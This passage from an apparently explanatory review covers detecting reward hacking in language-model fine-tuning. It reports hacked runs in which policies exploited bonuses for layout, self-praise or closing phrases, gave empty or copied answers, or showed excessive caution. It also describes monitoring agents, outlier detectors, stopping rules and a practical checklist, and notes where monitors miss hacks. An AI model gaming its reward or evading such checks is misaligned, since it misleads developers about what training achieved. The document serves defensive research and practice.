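| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | 7.0 | no hacking | no hacking |
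| Bonus for closing phrase | no hacking | no hacking | 43.2 | 10.7 |

Every hacked model scored 3.0 to 11.3 points lower than its cleanly trained counterpart on the benchmark for its task. On Arena-Hard, four of the six hacked models stayed within a point of the untrained model. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored slightly above it, although it had lost 8 points on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features as the training proxy. Arena-Hard would also have raised a false alarm, because the VerInstruct model trained on the clean score dropped to 8.5.

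On HealthBench, two hacked models still beat the untrained one, so a developer who compared results only before and after training would have seen a small improvement. Only a comparison with the clean run shows how much the bonus reduced the possible gain.

### An agent that reads the training log

A developer using an ordinary reward has no clean score and doesn't know what the shortcut is, so Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that looks for hacking in the training log. The agent receives the prompts, outputs, grading criteria and proxy rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It can sample outputs from any step, run statistical checks, write Python code and record hypotheses.

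With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, the agent's estimate of when hacking began was inside the reference range in four of the six hacked runs and 5 or 6 steps early in the other two. When a run had several trials, the estimate is their average. Single trials in four of the runs typically varied by about 8 steps. Each trial cost about five cents.

General coding agents with the same logs also detected hacking in all six runs, but some of their estimates of when it began were far off. On HealthBench, one agent placed the onset of self-praise 302 steps too early. A simpler monitor, which read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing the steps, raised no alarm in three runs. If a fifth of outputs contain a shortcut, a sample of three misses it 51% of the time.

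The agent succeeded by comparing outputs over time. It sampled the whole run, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at several steps, and then searched the region where it became more common. In a trial with a different underlying model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It correctly noticed that the final outputs were hacked, but had checked so little in between that it dated the start of the VerInstruct word hack to step 631 instead of 116.

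These tests only partly answer the three questions about early warning. The agent had complete logs, so it could use late outputs, where the shortcut was obvious, to search for early traces. An agent monitoring a run in progress would not yet have those outputs. The published scores cover only the six runs with hacking, so an agent that always raised an alarm would have lost no points. The two runs without hacking could have provided a first test of false alarms. The failed trial took place during the agent's development and used one of the six logs later used for scoring, so the agent's designers already knew about at least one of the hacks.

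### Outliers in a reward model's internal space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for hacked outputs inside the reward model. Their reward model compresses each response into a vector and predicts people's preferences from that vector alone. With $X$ for the responses, $S$ for their vectors and $Y$ for the preference, training maximises

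$$I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards vectors that predict preferences, and the second penalises vectors for retaining anything else about the response.

The detector compares the vector $s$ of each new response with the vectors of responses from the supervised model, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

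$$d^2=(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in units of the usual spread in each direction. Suppose two independent dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 2 units from the mean in the first dimension has a squared distance of $d^2=4$, while one 0.5 units from the mean in the second has $d^2=25$. If the vectors are normally distributed, a supervised response is at least that far out with probability 0.14 in the first case and 0.000004 in the second. The detector flags responses for which this probability is below 0.01, and the share of flagged responses is the warning signal.

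Miao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they showed known patterns such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. These responses had much larger distances than the others. With a standard reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, while win rates against the supervised model fell late in training. Miao and colleagues recommend using the signal for early stopping and for choosing training settings.

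Unlike a check for a particular phrase, this detector needs no description of the exploit. But the labels came from a list of known patterns, so they can't be used to measure how well it catches unlisted ones. Miao and colleagues also note that the flagged share rises when outliers appear, which is true by construction because the share counts outliers.

False alarms are a risk because a policy that has really improved may also move away from the supervised model. In the plots, most ordinary responses stay close to that model, but the nominal 1% false-alarm rate assumes that the vectors are normally distributed. Miao and colleagues filter out extreme vectors to enforce this. If they estimate the covariance after filtering, the detector will flag more than 1% of ordinary responses. A developer could measure the real rate on new outputs from the supervised model before training starts.

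The main obstacle for a small team is that the method requires this special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses. Miao and colleagues also propose penalising the distance during training. This improved results, but a low share of flagged responses is then weaker evidence of a healthy run, because the policy has been trained to produce it.

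### Stopping after two drops

A developer with a held-out score can stop training when it falls. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) test a rule that ends a run after two consecutive drops and keeps the best checkpoint. They designed it for computing platforms that run many customers' training jobs, where stopping a failed job frees its processors for others.

The rule was tested only in a simulator. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement-learning jobs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept rising, apart from noise. The rule received scores every 15% of a run. Precision and recall here measure how well each rule picked out the hacking jobs.

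| Rule | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Healthy jobs stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive drops | 98.3 | 99.3 | 1.5 |
| Stop every run at 65% | 57.1 | 100 | 64.5 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0 | 38.3 | 24.7 |

The last column understates how often each rule stops healthy reinforcement-learning jobs. A rule that stops every reinforcement-learning job stops 100% of the healthy ones, but the table gives 64.5%. The calculation apparently includes other types of fine-tuning job, which that rule never stops. The two-drop rule stops about 2.3% of healthy jobs when only reinforcement-learning jobs are counted.

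The assumption that scores keep rising in a healthy run matters more, because many real runs level off, as Ghosh and colleagues' did after about 500 steps. If the scores on a plateau differ only by independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a 1/6 chance of being in descending order, and ten evaluations have a 77% chance of including at least one such sequence. Stopping at that point does little harm, because the rule keeps the best checkpoint, but the developer might wrongly blame the reward.

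More noise also made the rule less reliable in the simulator. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in the held-out score, recall fell to 88.9%, and after the same correction the rule stopped about 11% of healthy reinforcement-learning jobs. If one run in sixteen were hacking, as in Su's experiments, only about 35% of the rule's alarms would be correct. A score based on 100 yes-or-no answers has a standard error of up to 0.05, though using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the noise in comparisons between them.

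The two-drop rule can't fire until at least one full evaluation interval after the peak. In the simulator, testing every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned computing time, every 15% saved 9.9%, and every 30% saved 0.7%. The rule depends on the held-out scorer, though not on the form of the exploit, so it would have been useless for Su's suspect run, where the same judge graded both training and evaluation. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay on real training records.

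### Stress tests for the scorer

An evaluator stress test changes an output in a way that shouldn't improve it and measures whether the score rises. Su ran one by rewriting answers with headings, and Zhao and colleagues ran a cruder one by submitting empty replies to a judge. A developer can run such tests before training, so they give the earliest warning available. But Su and Zhao both chose their tests after a policy had revealed the exploit. Their results show that a stress test can confirm a weakness, and Zhao's also show that other judges share it. They don't show that a test chosen in advance would have found the weakness.

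Evidence from systems other than language models is hard to apply to fine-tuning. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on agents in video games, simulated robots and grid-based tasks. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the detectors reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. None of the detectors was a stress test, and two of them compare the proxy reward with the true score, which the developer of a translation or summarisation model can't compute during training.

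The same three researchers studied stress tests in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026). Wang and colleagues group this paper with work on detectors for DPO and for systems other than language models. The paper's results therefore give limited support for using stress tests to protect a GRPO run that trains against a judge.

### Signals that cost almost nothing

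Most small teams will rely on metrics that their training code already produces or can compute in a few lines. The failed runs described earlier show which of these metrics changed when something went wrong, but not how often the same metrics change in healthy runs.

| Signal | Failure it would have shown | Failure it would miss | Harmless cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward component | Brevity reward rising without correctness (Li and colleagues) | Openers accepted by a judge that gives a single score (Zhao and colleagues) | Policies often learn format before content |
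| Validity rate | Translations into the wrong language (Liu and colleagues) | Copied hints in the right format (Moya and colleagues) | Errors in the parser or language identifier |
| Output length | Replies of fewer than 30 tokens (Zhao and colleagues) | Wrong answers of fixed length (Moya and colleagues) | Longer reasoning that improves accuracy |
| KL divergence | Sharp rise as replies became openers (Zhao and colleagues) | An exploit that was already fairly common | Useful learning on a hard task |
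| Sudden jump in score | Judged accuracy rising from 5% to 95% (Su) | The slow spread of the layout in CHERRL | The policy learning to use answer tags |
| Highest-scoring outputs | An unrelated exercise after the answer (Rahman and colleagues) | False statements that the reader can't check | Unusual but correct answers |

Logging each reward component separately is the most useful of these checks for a composite reward. It needs no extra measurements and shows which component is producing the gain. CHERRL's gap, for example, is the average of one component. A single judge score has no components to separate, so the developer has to add an independent measure, such as validity or agreement with a reference answer.

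The validity rate is the easiest to interpret, since a fall in it is a failure by definition once the developer has ruled out errors in the checker. Length and language checks are as easy to run and were useful in the translation runs. KL divergence is harder to interpret, because a policy can switch entirely to a rare fault at a moderate divergence, and a useful change can produce a divergence just as large. The top-$p$ rule from the puzzle experiments is more specific, because it identifies individual outputs that the starting model would almost never have produced.

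A jump in the score, like the one in Su's suspect run, is a reason to check the outputs against reference answers immediately. A smooth curve does not rule out hacking, since the reward climbed steadily in many hacked runs.

Watching more signals also produces more false alarms. If each of the six signals has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 checkpoints, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 70%. When an easily computed signal raises an alarm, the developer should therefore read the outputs and decide whether to stop based only on what they contain.

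### How many outputs to read

If a share $f$ of outputs has a fault, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one faulty output with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. For a 95% chance, the sample must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a developer needs to sample 59 outputs if the fault occurs in 5% of outputs, and 299 if it occurs in 1%. For a rare fault that occurs in a fraction $f$ of outputs, the required sample is about $3/f$. If a sample of 59 outputs contains no fault, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all outputs contain one.

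The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every faulty output. A reader who notices only half of them needs to read 119 outputs to find a fault that affects 5% of outputs. The calculation also assumes independent samples, so the developer should read one output from each of 59 prompts rather than 59 answers to a few prompts.

Reading only the highest-scoring output in each group reduces the work. In the earlier example, where a fault in 1% of outputs appears in 7.7% of the winners from groups of eight, reading 38 winners gives a 95% chance of finding the fault. This helps less when faulty outputs don't always score highest, and a fault that lowers the score will seldom appear among the winners. It is therefore worth reading a few random outputs too, mainly to catch formatting problems and training collapse.

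A single measurement can show that a fault exists but not that training is reinforcing it. Wang and colleagues recommend identifying a candidate shortcut, measuring its frequency at widely spaced checkpoints, and then examining the period when it rises more closely. The evidence is convincing if the shortcut was once rare, then became more common, and later outputs still earn high rewards for using it.

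### A routine for a small training run

The table gives the steps in order. "Tested" means an experiment compared results with and without the step, or measured the step's accuracy on real runs. "Practice" means the step is based on past failures or arithmetic alone.

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1. Write each rule for a valid output as code, and run it on good human-written examples to find false rejections. | Practice |
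| Before | 2. Score deliberately bad outputs, such as empty replies, copies of the prompt, doubled answers and correct answers with added text. | Practice; tests so far mostly followed known exploits |
| Before | 3. Put a gate on the rules that matter most, after checking that the starting model passes them often enough to learn. | Tested by Liu and colleagues for translation |
| Before | 4. Remove demonstrations that exploit the reward. | Tested by Khalifa and colleagues |
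| Before | 5. Reserve prompts and a scorer whose errors differ from the reward's, and record the starting model's results. | Practice; He and colleagues' runs show why the scorer matters |
| During | 6. Log each reward component, validity, length, language and KL divergence separately. | Practice |
| During | 7. Every 5% of the run, save a checkpoint and measure the held-out score. Pause after two drops that together exceed the noise. | Simulation only, by Zhang and colleagues, without the noise condition |
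| During | 8. At the same points, read the winners from 38 groups and about ten random outputs. | Practice, with the sampling sum |
| During | 9. After any alarm or sudden jump, compare outputs with reference answers or have a person grade them before continuing. | Practice; this exposed the hacking in Su's run |
| After | 10. Choose the checkpoint by the held-out score and not by the training reward. | Practice; the slide agent's reward was higher after it stopped making slides |
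| After | 11. If the outputs look hacked, trace the shortcut back through the checkpoints to find the last healthy one. | Tested by Wang and colleagues on six hacked runs, with an agent |
| After | 12. Have people compare the chosen model with the starting model on fresh prompts, without knowing which is which. | Practice |

Reading outputs takes the most time. At 30 seconds per output, reading 48 outputs at each of 20 checkpoints takes eight hours. A team without that much time could read every output at the first few checkpoints and after any alarm, and only the ten highest-scoring outputs at the rest. Reading those ten still gives a 55% chance of catching the 1% fault in the example above, and an 89% chance once the fault has reached 2.7% of samples.
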